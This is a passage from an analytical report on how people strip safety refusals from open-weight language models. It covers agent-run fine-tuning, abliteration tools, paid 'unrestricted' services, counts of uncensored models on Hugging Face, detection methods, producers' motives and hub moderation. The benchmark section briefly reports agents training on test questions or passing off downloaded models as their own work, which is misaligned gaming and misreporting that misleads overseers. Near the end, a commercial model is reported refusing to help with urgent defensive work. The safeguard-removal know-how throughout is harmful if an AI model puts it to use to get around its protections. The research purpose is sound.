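The best measurements are of fine-tuning in general. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents four small base models, which have learned from text but have not been further trained as assistants. Each agent had ten hours on one data-centre processor, and no starting code or data, to raise a model's score on a test of a skill such as mathematics or coding. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 ran out of time on its first attempt at training, cut down the data, fixed a fault that stopped the model from loading and raised the model's coding score from 0 to 37.3 per cent. The agent cost $4.62, and the processor for such a run costs up to about $30.

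The best agent averaged 23.2 per cent across all the tests, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions trained by the models' developers. Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports 36.5 per cent for an OpenAI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8 per cent for the developer's version of that model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), published the same month, reports that an open-weight agent of about 35 billion parameters scored 29.95, slightly above GPT-5.5 at 27.80. A person could run an agent of that size on their own equipment, where no company could refuse or notice the request.

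None of these experiments involved removing refusals, which is probably easier because the person starts with a finished assistant and only has to change one behaviour. If the developer also publishes the base model, somebody could avoid having to remove refusals by using an agent to train that model into an assistant, since base models have had little or no refusal training. For now, the result would be worse than the official version. Rank and colleagues also had their agents optimise for one test at a time, which is a much narrower task than building a good general assistant.

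Direct evidence on removal comes from individuals. In *omara's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user omara reports using Claude Code to get past an open-weight model's refusals, says it was quite easy, and concludes that the work is coming to require little or no technical knowledge. The post includes no measurements.

*White box attacks on the best open weight model*, another LessWrong post, is more informative. Its author, a former quantitative trader with about a month's experience in AI safety, tried in early 2026 to get past the refusals of Kimi K2.5, a very large model from Moonshot. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing much of the code and $650 of rented computing, the author got detailed answers to all 16 harmful questions chosen for a close test. The method changed the model's input and internal activity while it ran, but not its weights, so it produced no modified model to share.

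The author thinks the agent could not have done this unaided. It dealt well with errors that stopped the program but overlooked problems that only wasted money, such as a conversion that would have occupied the rented machines for hours. It also ignored memory limits until the author raised them. The author estimates that a second attempt would cost at most $150, so most of the money went on learning. This case fairly represents what an agent could do for a beginner in early 2026. It replaced the ability to write the code but not the judgement to notice that something had gone wrong, and a trader used to technical work has more of that judgement than most people.

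### Paying for access

Someone who doesn't want to run any of this software can rent a model that someone else has already changed. Abliteration.ai offers an "unrestricted" version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, through its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. It markets the service to security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. Plans start at $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026).

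That headline overstates what the customer gets. The company sells access to models it has already stripped, and by its own description it does not remove safeguards from a model that a customer brings. Mills also credits the service with stripping major models in under ten minutes, but that appears to be a result the Financial Times got with Heretic months before the service launched. Venice.ai, which commissioned its own uncensored model, runs a similar business and charges from $0.20 per million input tokens. It also offers a model that someone made with Heretic.

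Customers of such a service need neither hardware nor knowledge of machine learning, so they fall in the lowest tier of Zhang's skill scale, alongside anyone who can use a chatbot. The service does restore a point of control, because the operator could turn a customer away. Hadley argues that companies hosting stripped models are well placed to check who is using them at scale. Such controls require a willing operator or a government that can compel one. Abliteration.ai advertises that it retains no data by default.

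### What the tools leave undone

Hardware is still an obstacle for the largest models. The program by Dombrowski and colleagues can handle up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight data-centre processors, and in 2025 it could not spread the work over several such machines. Running Kimi K2.5 took five processors at $18 an hour. The experimenter judged that Heretic would need substantial changes to process the model, partly because the model divides much of its work among 384 specialised components and uses only a few at a time. The largest models on Hugging Face made with Heretic were a fifth of the size, and seemed to the experimenter to still refuse about 30 per cent of requests. Producers mostly work on much smaller models. In the survey by 10a Labs, 41 per cent of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards.

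Larger models are more useful to an attacker. Dombrowski and colleagues found that safeguards make a bigger difference to dangerous capabilities in larger models. Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because the barrier disappears once somebody with enough hardware hosts a model without its safeguards for others to use. Researchers have already used targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

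The second gap is hazardous training data, because removing refusals doesn't restore knowledge that a developer filtered out. A coding agent could prepare the files and run the training needed to restore it, but the attacker would have to find a reliable source or trust the agent to choose one. Dombrowski and colleagues published more than a thousand questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks to test whether models comply, but they deliberately left out the answers, which are this kind of data.

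*Checking the result* may be the hardest part to automate. Software can count refusals, but the count can mislead. In the Kimi experiment, a basic test would have counted a bedtime story as a success because it contained no refusal, so another language model had to judge whether each reply addressed the question. Rank and colleagues also caught some agents training on the test questions, or downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. A beginner who asks an agent to remove a safeguard may be unable to tell what it did.

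An edit can also damage a model in ways its owner doesn't notice. Hadley notes that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest ones. Dombrowski and colleagues found that abliteration, the easier method for a novice, preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did. A model that still answers ordinary questions well may nevertheless answer dangerous ones badly.

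Nobody has a satisfactory way to measure those. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but knew of none and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk. Instead, they estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it answers by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. If a model scores 60 per cent on the test, and tampering raises the share of dangerous requests it answers from 10 to 95 per cent, the estimate rises from 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 to 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. This calculation assumes that the model is about as reliable at writing long instructions as it is at answering multiple-choice questions, and there is no strong reason to believe that.

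An attacker faces the same problem with fewer resources. Hadley tested two stripped models that complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests for help with terrorism, but he points out that confident nonsense gives no uplift. How much this protects anyone depends on the task. A fraudster can judge a scam message by reading it, and someone who asks for a program can run it. But a mistake in a laboratory procedure may only show up after weeks of work, if at all, and the people who most need a model's help with the procedure are the least able to spot the mistake. *Fool's Gold* proposes a defence that exploits this weakness by making a model comply but give misleading answers once an attacker has removed its refusals.

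## Counting modified models on public hubs

Estimates of how many people remove safeguards, and of how much faster they did so after Heretic appeared, are based on counts of the modified models they publish. Researchers, journalists and hobbyists have counted from about 600 of these models on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 15,000 in 2026. The number grew, but much of the difference arises because they counted different things.

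To count modified models, researchers have to decide which models qualify, search for candidates, remove false matches, deal with copies, estimate how much people use the models and test some of them. Three studies have done most of this on a large scale.

| | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 | Early March 2026 |
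| Search | Keywords | Keywords, names of well-known models, a directory, applications | Keywords, 15 known producers |
| Sorting | Fixed rules | Neural network on a graph of related models | GPT-5, in one pass |
| Candidates sorted | Total not given | 17,104 | 17,727 |
| Total counted | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Models tested | 20 modified, 5 unmodified | 84 marked uncensored, 22 marked censored | None |
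| Harmful requests answered | 80.0% against 19.2% | 69.3% against 23.1% | Not measured |

### What belongs in the count

10a Labs counted models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, while Lin and colleagues counted any text-generating model without proper content filters and ethical safeguards, whoever made it. Their definition includes base models, which have no refusals to remove. Mistral itself released one of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which tops the study's list with almost 20 million downloads.

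This choice greatly affects the download figures. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million altogether. Five base models in the top ten account for 50 million downloads, and two official Mistral chat models account for another 22.6 million. At least 40 per cent of the downloads were therefore of models that nobody had tampered with.

The wider definition suits someone who wants to know what criminals could use, because a fraudster doesn't care whether a model lost its refusals or never had any. But a developer who wants to know how often people strip refusals out needs a count that excludes base models.

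For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched for repositories (the folders in which a hub stores a model's files) whose names, tags or descriptions contain words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "jailbreak". The list also includes "roleplay", although a model built to play characters may still refuse harmful requests, and "unsafe", which could match a model trained to recognise unsafe text. Later filters removed other types of AI, such as image generators, but did not test whether anyone had weakened a model's safeguards. The 8,608 models are best understood as text models whose publishers describe them in these terms.

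### Finding and sorting candidates

Testing every model is impractical. Hugging Face had over 700,000 language models by June 2024, and installing one takes ten minutes or more, according to Lin and colleagues. A single machine would need more than 13 years for the installations alone. All three studies therefore relied mainly on metadata, the descriptive information that publishers supply.

Publishers often leave important details out of a model's description, so Lin and colleagues also used its ancestry, drawing a graph that links each model to the models and datasets it was built from. A model made by training an uncensored model on toxic text is probably uncensored too, even if its description doesn't mention safeguards. The researchers labelled 2,436 models by hand, half of them uncensored, along with 171 datasets. They then trained a neural network to label the rest from their descriptions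 and their neighbours in the graph. In a later test, one model with this sort of ancestry and an uninformative description answered almost 93 per cent of harmful requests.

The network's labels matched the researchers' for 98.9 per cent of the models, compared with 85.4 per cent for Llama 3.3, which was given the same metadata, and 74.2 per cent for keyword matching. The two lower scores are a reason for caution about the other two studies, since one used keywords and the other used GPT-5, though GPT-5 is more capable than Llama 3.3. The 98.9 per cent probably overstates the network's accuracy, because the researchers also took their labels from descriptions, and most of their uncensored examples were models that the publishers had tagged as uncensored. The figure measures how well the network reproduces such labels, which may differ from how the models behave. The network also marked one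 of Meta's safety-trained Llama models as uncensored, apparently because its description warns about unpredictable output. It missed another model with "uncensored" in its name because the publisher had supplied almost no other information.

10a Labs searched with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and gathered everything from 15 known producers. GPT-5 sorted the results into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges, 178 malicious datasets and 5,367 false positives. The false positives are the 30.3 per cent of candidates that GPT-5 rejected, not a measure of its errors. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so it could not report their precision (the share of accepted candidates that belong in the count) or recall (the share of real cases that GPT-5 accepted).

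The true number of cases among the candidates is the number accepted, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If GPT-5 had 90 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall, the true number would be 12,360 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 13,905. With the two percentages swapped, it would be 10,987. If they were equal, the total would be correct, but the list would still contain some wrong models.

### Copies and originals

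Most entries in these studies are copies. Compressed versions make up 66 per cent of the 10a Labs total and 75 per cent of the total from Lin and colleagues. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, at least 4,609 of the 8,608 repositories contain files in GGUF, a format that redistributors commonly use.

Without these entries, the three totals are similar, though largely by coincidence. About 4,000 repositories remain in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2,951 in Lin and colleagues' study, and 4,018 originals and merges in the survey by 10a Labs. Lin and colleagues stopped collecting eight months before 10a Labs did. At the survey's average of 89 originals a month before Heretic, 10a Labs would have had only about 1,600 by that date, and fewer if output was growing. Its narrower criteria happen to offset the later end date. 10a Labs ignored models published before 2024, whereas Lin and colleagues went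 back to 2022 and included base models.

Estimates of how many people can remove refusals should exclude copies, because copying a model doesn't require that skill. Copies do matter when estimating how easily an attacker can find a model, or how hard it would be for a hub to withdraw it.

Labels separate the two only approximately. 10a Labs counts repositories, but two repositories can hold identical weights, and one repository can hold several compressed versions of the same model. Checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, can identify exact duplicates but can't match a compressed copy to its original, because compression changes the file.

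### The figures in the press

Journalists usually report how many models carry a certain label. In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that more than 6,500 models were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July. Both figures are about half of what 10a Labs had found by March, probably because a search for a few labels misses publishers who use other words, while 10a Labs used dozens of terms and also searched by producer. Deletions may explain some of the gap, because one account with 936 of the survey's compressed copies has since disappeared from the hub.

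A specialist online catalogue lists more than 15,000 abliterated models by over 3,600 authors. It counts models made by fine-tuning as abliterated and lists every compressed version, so its total should be compared with the survey's 12,360 repositories rather than the 3,471 originals. Hugging Face was gaining around 1,000 such repositories a month in early 2026. At that rate, the survey's total would have passed 15,000 by about June.

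The tenfold rise that NPR reported needs similarly careful interpretation. Arditi and colleagues published the finding behind abliteration only in 2024, so the count started close to zero. Part of the rise also comes from a change in how people remove safeguards. In mid-2025 Lin and colleagues could identify only 548 abliterated models, not counting compressed copies, compared with 1,620 trained or fine-tuned ones. A year later abliterated models outnumbered all other uncensored models, according to research cited by NPR from NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre. The number of abliterated models must therefore have grown faster than the total number of uncensored models.

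All these counts are small compared with the whole hub. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late 2026, so 15,000 modified models would be less than half a per cent of the total. The share among chat models must be higher, because the total includes translation models, image generators and many others that nobody would want to uncensor.

### Whether the labelled models comply

A model's label is only its publisher's description, so testing is needed to show whether the model still refuses unsafe requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests. GPT-5 judged the replies, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7 per cent of the time about whether a model had complied. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of requests, and the unmodified ones with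 19.2 per cent. 10a Labs cite 74.1 per cent for the modified models, from an earlier version of the paper. The unmodified models varied widely, and one from DeepSeek complied with 39 per cent of requests.

The difference is too large to be an accident, but it may not apply to all 8,608 repositories. Sokhansanj chose the 20 models using a program that ranked candidates by size, with extra weight for recent releases, rather than at random. The smallest one chosen has 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the collection is about 8 billion, so the test left out the models that people most often modify. Eighteen of the 20 also have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the result is weak evidence about models that matched only on "roleplay". Some of the requests concern Chinese political rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty,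 and many people outside China would not consider those requests unsafe.

Lin and colleagues drew 48 uncensored models at random, 12 for each of four methods, and then added the models from which these derived. Of those parent models, 36 evidently counted as uncensored too, bringing the total to 84, and the other 22 served as the censored comparison. The paper describes all 84 as a random sample, though only the first 48 were drawn at random. The researchers sent each model 55 harmful requests and counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases.

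| Method | Modified models: requests answered | Their parents: requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Abliteration | 68.0% | 12.5% |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% |

Only the first two methods made much difference. People who merged or compressed models had mostly started from models that already answered instead of refusing. This is further evidence that the number of copies doesn't measure how often people remove refusals.

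The researchers concluded that all 84 models were uncensored, but the sample is too small to show that the whole list is accurate. It includes only 12 of the 8,647 compressed models. If 22 per cent of those 8,647 were wrongly marked as uncensored, a random sample of 12 would contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The real error rate is probably much lower, because a compressed copy behaves like the model it was made from, but the test can't show that.

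Compliance rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, gave 20 harmful requests to each of 14 models and looked for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each reply. By this measure, Google's official Gemma 2 complied 5 per cent of the time, Meta's official Llama 3.1 57 per cent and an official Mistral chat model 95 per cent. The three models fine-tuned to be uncensored scored between 82 and 97 per cent. The official Mistral model fell within that range, so its ordinary label was not a sign of working refusals.

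Publishers' own test results deserve at least as much caution. Stokel-Walker mentions an uploader who reports that their abliterated model refuses just 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. *Ablating Safety* (2026), a study of how to measure the removal of safeguards in models for security work, treats a fall in refusals as evidence only of surface removal. To show that a modified model is more useful, a tester would need to find that it does better on security tasks and has kept its other abilities.

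### Detecting changes from the inside

Testing behaviour takes many requests, and a publisher could train a model to refuse the well-known test questions while answering others. Messenger tried to detect tampering from a model's internal activity. The method uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. A program records the activity that each prompt produces in the middle of the model, finds the direction that best separates the two groups and calculates

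separation = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ typical spread within the groups.

Messenger set the pass mark at 3.5. Six of the seven official chat models scored between 4.5 and 8.4, and base models scored below 1. Abliteration lowered Llama 3.1's score from 5.67 to 3.33. The Mistral model that complied readily scored 1.39, so the method detected a misleading label.

The program's verdict matched the label for 10 of the 14 models, using pass marks recalculated each time from the other 13. In two of the four mismatches, the model's behaviour supported the program's verdict. In the other two, the program was wrong. An abliterated Gemma model scored 4.54, barely below the original's 4.66, yet complied with every request. A fine-tuned version of Llama scored 5.45 and complied with 97 per cent of requests.

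Messenger has a second check for such cases, which compares the separating direction with the one in a trusted copy of the original. The paper reports that this check catches the Gemma model, but that is doubtful. A model fails if the similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20 per cent, and the reported averages for the Gemma model, 0.83 and about 15 per cent, are within both limits. Neither check catches the fine-tuned Llama, and Messenger accepts that methods of this kind can't detect such a change. This is a serious gap, because fine-tuning is one of the two main ways of removing refusals. The scores are also noisy, and in 62 per cent of the measurements the margin of error included the pass mark.

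The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model on a data-centre processor, so scanning 12,360 repositories would take less than six days, though downloading them would take much longer. The results would be too unreliable for a definitive count, but they could help researchers choose which models to test. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) applies a related approach to image models, examining the weights so that nobody has to produce illegal pictures to find out what a model can do.

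### Downloads and people

The number of modified models is a poor measure of how many people use them, so researchers also look at downloads. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, but had no figures for 837 of them. By comparison, one ordinary model from Alibaba had 38.4 million at the time. Some individual modified models have since become very popular. In late 2026, Hugging Face showed 1.73 million downloads for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B labelled as made with Heretic, compared with 7.52 million for the official model.

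These figures count requests to the hub's servers rather than individual users. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the servers count requests for certain "query files", so that a model split into many files isn't counted many times. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that the figures are not deduplicated by user and that publishers must pay for data on unique downloaders. A post in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* adds that requests for a small settings file count even when a program requests information about the file without downloading it.

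A developer whose software downloads a model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and rents it to 5,000 customers adds only one. In the thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complains that the hub missed real downloads made by two routes but counted a download of a dummy settings file. Users have also seen all-time totals fall from one day to the next, so the hub presumably revises them.

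Download counts are also an uncertain guide to which versions people run. Sokhansanj found that repositories marked as quantized (compressed) made up 47.5 per cent of the collection but only 10.1 per cent of its downloads, and concluded that people mostly use the full-precision versions. That may be right, but many people who want a quantized model get it elsewhere. 10a Labs found that 43 per cent of the applications in its survey mention Ollama, a program with its own library of ready-to-run models, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Download counts are useful for comparing similar models on one hub over the same period, but they can't support a claim about how many people use uncensored models.

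### What hub counts miss

All three studies took their models from Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues then searched five other hubs for the same models and found 3,826 of them, or 33 per cent. Because they searched for names they already had, they would have missed any model published only on another hub. Sokhansanj considers these other hubs much less important and notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on one of them, ModelScope. However, Lin and colleagues found 1,670 of the models there.

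People also keep copies that no hub search would find. Park's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only file-sharing service whose users store open-weight models in case the originals disappear, and earn extra credit for keeping the rarest ones. At the end of November 2026 it had 33 entries, 23 of them abliterated models. Park matched the files to their sources by checksum and found that every source was still on Hugging Face. The service therefore added no distinct models to the count, but its members could keep sharing their copies if Hugging Face deleted the originals. Stokel-Walker reports that in October Hugging Face removed a model marketed for offensive hacking, while other models from the same uploader stayed up.

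The largest gap in hub counts is the models that people modify but never share, which probably include any that a state unit or criminal group makes for its own use. The counts can show that at least several hundred people know how to remove refusals, and how quickly a new model is likely to have a public derivative. But they can't be used to estimate how many dangerous groups have the same skill, and a fall in the count could just mean that producers had moved elsewhere.

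### Making a defensible count

A researcher who wanted a more reliable figure could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the definition before searching, and say whether it includes base models, merges, role-play models and datasets.
2. Collect everything within a few days, and save the list with the search term that produced each entry, so that others can remove a doubtful term and recount.
3. Have two people independently label random samples of both the accepted and the rejected candidates. With 400 in each sample, the estimated error rates should be within about five percentage points of the true ones. The rejected sample matters because if GPT-5 had been wrong about just 5 per cent of its 5,367 rejections, the survey by 10a Labs would have missed 268 cases.
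4. Report originals, merges and compressed copies separately, and use checksums to remove exact duplicates.
5. Test a random sample of originals for each method and size alongside their unmodified parents, with the same requests, and score the quality of the answers as well as the refusals.
6. Give downloads for a stated period, and don't convert them into users.
7. List the hubs and private channels that the search did not cover.

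Even careful counts can mislead when combined or compared. The three studies' totals add up to 32,566, which must include many repositories more than once. The catalogue's 15,000 models are 25 times the 600 abliterated models of 2024, but that ratio doesn't measure growth because the catalogue covers more methods and counts every compressed copy. To measure growth, a researcher has to repeat the same search with the same definition, and keep the earlier list to see which models have since disappeared.

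## The hobbyists and companies that make and repackage modified models

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models on Hugging Face. Of these, 61 per cent had published only one original, while 22 accounts had made 31 per cent of all the originals.

| Producers | Accounts | Original models | Average each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published one model | 644 | 644 | 1 |
| The 22 most productive | 22 | 1,076 | 49 |
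| Everyone else | 389 | 1,751 | 4.5 |

The true split may be less lopsided. 10a Labs searched most thoroughly for the work of producers it already knew to be prolific, so it probably missed more of the smaller producers' work. Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can have several and a team can share one.

The busiest accounts specialise. One has made 192 models, 61 per cent of them from Chinese originals. Another has been fine-tuning models on data without refusals since January 2024, nearly two years before Heretic automated abliteration. A developer who releases a popular model can expect accounts like these to try to remove its safeguards, even if the other thousand don't.

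Redistribution is even more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts repackage uncensored models, but the three largest published 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The operator of the third-largest account claims to belong to the team behind the largest. If that is true, two operations made more than half of the copies.

Some redistributors have no particular interest in uncensored models. The third account has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so its 364 uncensored ones are about 1.4 per cent of its output. (10a Labs give 6 per cent, which doesn't match their own totals.) A community of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers contributed another 218 uncensored models.

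Only 24 per cent of producers also redistribute, or about 250 accounts. That leaves some 800 that only produce and 760 that only redistribute.

### Conversion on request

Someone who needs a compressed version of a new model could make one, but asking a redistributor is easier. The largest redistributor takes public requests on Hugging Face, where about 3,000 discussions have accumulated, though they may not all concern uncensored models. By its own description, the team converts models with partly automated software and publishes the results under its own name for anyone to download.

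Redistributors can convert a model without the producer's involvement or knowledge. 10a Labs saw no sign that the two coordinate, and in the cases it observed, conversions followed users' requests rather than producers' release schedules. Each participant therefore needs to put in fairly little effort. Users request the models they want from the hundreds that appear each month, and redistributors supply the hardware and an established process for converting them.

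The average of 2.4 repackagings per original is 8,164 copies divided by 3,471 originals. It is above one partly because different machines need different formats, and partly because redistributors who don't coordinate sometimes convert the same model. The number of copies varies widely between originals. Other people have made about 1,800 copies of the 192 models from the prolific producer mentioned above, an average of more than nine each. Without that producer, the overall average falls to about 1.9, and many originals probably have no copies at all.

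Downloads are similarly concentrated. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top 5 per cent of providers account for over 60 per cent of downloads. Convenience seems to explain some of this concentration. One family of uncensored models is used in 30 per cent of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because it is in Ollama's library, where a programmer can add it with one command.

### What producers say they want

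The motive people state most openly is a dislike of refusals. Stokel-Walker reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls safety training "censorship". Weidmann told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will entrench themselves permanently. Many users simply complain that chatbots refuse innocuous requests.

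It is harder to find evidence that producers are reacting to political censorship in particular. They modify many Chinese models, which decline some political questions, but 10a Labs thinks they choose Alibaba's Qwen mostly because it is widely used. Two other leading producers take 83 and 69 per cent of their models from Western families, which would be odd if they mainly objected to Chinese political rules.

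Fiction and role-play are easier to see in what people build and sell. Of the 1,643 applications in the survey, 92 (under 6 per cent) are for sexual role-play or storytelling. This share must understate the demand, because people can write the same stories with general chatbots, which make up 37 per cent of the applications. Venice.ai sells a separate role-play model at $0.50 per million input tokens, more than twice the price of its general uncensored model.

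Others want the models for their work. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter of the research centre NCITE said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Guézennec (2026), a French trainer, writes in *IA sans censure (abliterated)* that he puts the same question to Claude and to an uncensored model to show his students what safety training does.

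Income is the obvious motive for companies such as Venice.ai and Abliteration.ai. Reputation as a motive is mostly an inference, but a reasonable one, because some uploaders advertise their models' low refusal rates. The file-sharing service described in *LibreAGI* makes status part of its rules by giving users four times the basic credit for keeping the only remaining copy of a model. The service's stated aim is for open models to outlive the sites that host them.

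Weidmann has defended his views in public under his own name, and there is little reason to doubt that he holds them. He also maintains that most of the demand for models without safeguards comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese news summary of Stokel-Walker's report. He can't know that, because users run the models on their own computers. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications in the survey as malicious by design, so the survey gives his claim little support. It doesn't refute the claim either, because a researcher can use a model for years without publishing an application.

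Companies' accounts of their customers deserve more suspicion. Abliteration.ai's list of intended users, for example, is marketing and doesn't show who buys the product. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company offered its new model in October to "defenders" who need strong hacking abilities. The article also cites a TechCrunch test in which the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing browser passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

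The larger gap is that interviewers talk to the few well-known producers. 10a Labs did not try to identify anyone, and almost nothing is known about the motives of the people behind the 644 accounts with a single model. Some may have been trying out a new tool.

Nearly all of these motives are reasons to publish the modified model, which is what matters most to a developer. A claim that a safeguard resists tampering could even attract people who want recognition for breaking it. The producer's good intentions don't limit what a stranger does with the file.

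### The Venice.ai commission

The same volunteers also distribute models that companies pay for, such as the uncensored version of Mistral Small that Venice.ai commissioned. Venice.ai sells access to 144 text, image, video and audio models, including ordinary closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The creator of its uncensored model, whom 10a Labs describes as a producer with hobbyist origins, also made the model family that powers 30 per cent of the surveyed applications.

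Venice.ai itself reported the model's low refusal rate. The model has 73 repackaged versions, about 30 times the average for an uncensored model, and some come from the two largest redistributors. These versions gave Venice.ai wide distribution, apparently without it paying the people who converted the model. The company can still make money from customers who lack the hardware or patience to run the model themselves.

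But the company also lost control of the model. If Venice.ai refused a paying customer, that customer could download one of the 73 versions instead. A government that regulated only the paid service would face the same problem. 10a Labs adds that action against the redistributors would affect both hobbyists and companies, since both depend on them.

Commercial hosting of uncensored models was still rare in autumn 2025. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, and found one uncensored model out of 529. Abliteration.ai has since entered the market, and in October 2026 it launched a second, cheaper model based on one of DeepSeek's.

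### What Hugging Face prohibits and what it removes

Hugging Face has chosen to moderate its hub lightly. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the central value and promised to help users and authors settle disputes among themselves, "intervening only when necessary". The current rules date from April 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy with commentary. They ban content designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and clear violations are "subject to immediate action". Hugging Face also reserves the right to act against content outside the listed categories, and ConductAtlas notes that it gives no criteria for this.

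The word "designed" matters a great deal because an uploader can truthfully say that an abliterated model has no particular purpose. Abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. It removes only the model's tendency to refuse and leaves its hacking ability roughly as it was.

Another Hugging Face rule might cover more modified models. Before uploading, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Deleting every refusal from a text model does more or less the opposite, but Hugging Face doesn't seem to apply the rule to such models. ConductAtlas elsewhere labels the rule as a duty of Australian users, so it may not bind everyone.

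Enforcement relies heavily on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This may deter people who don't want to argue with the repository's owner. The hub also scans files automatically, but eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, describes a scan for malicious code. That scan protects people who download a model but doesn't check what the model will help with.

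Hugging Face weighs each case in its context, and it can make a model less visible or restrict access to it instead of deleting it. In *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad, a staff member who had disabled a page for displaying prohibited content, offered to restore it once the owner removed the material or added guardrails. An uncensored model's publisher could hardly accept the same offer, because adding guardrails would defeat the model's purpose.

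The best-documented takedown of 2026 came in early October, when Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker reported in the newsletter Transformer that the same uploader still offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, the latter available to users who accepted some conditions. Other uploaders' models also remained, even though their descriptions promoted them for attacks. The makers of one claimed they had tested its ability to produce working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

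If the name decided the matter, an uploader can avoid the rule by choosing a blander name. GitHub also considers how people market an AI project, as one factor among several, but its default position on hacking tools is more permissive. It allows material with both offensive and defensive uses, assumes good intentions, and restricts access only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

### What survives a removal

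10a Labs conclude that removing the original upload of a model does little to reduce its availability, because copies remain in other accounts and in other libraries such as Ollama's. They cite the redistributor with 936 copies, whose account later disappeared from Hugging Face. They say those copies are still available elsewhere, but they don't report checking how many had duplicates, or whether Hugging Face or the owner deleted the account. Their general point is still sound for popular models, though an obscure model with a single copy could well disappear.

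Image models give a rough measure of how many models survive deletion. The hosting site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people after it changed its rules in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had reuploaded some of them to Hugging Face. The 5,000 models in the title equal at most a tenth of those Civitai deleted. More may have survived in places nobody checked, and more people would probably save a general-purpose text model than a likeness of one person. Even so, the deletion seems to have made most of those models harder to find.

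Some people are preparing for larger takedowns of modified models. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available if hubs take abliterated models down. The operators of the service described in *LibreAGI* publish a catalogue with enough technical detail for someone else to rebuild the network if their site closes.

### Whether hubs should remove them

One argument for leaving uncensored models up is that defenders need them. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that when an attacker broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a commercial model refused to help and the company turned to an open-weight one. The case shows that refusals can obstruct urgent, legitimate work. But the open-weight model was apparently Z.ai's official release, so the case is better evidence for publishing capable open-weight models than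 for hosting versions with the refusals removed.

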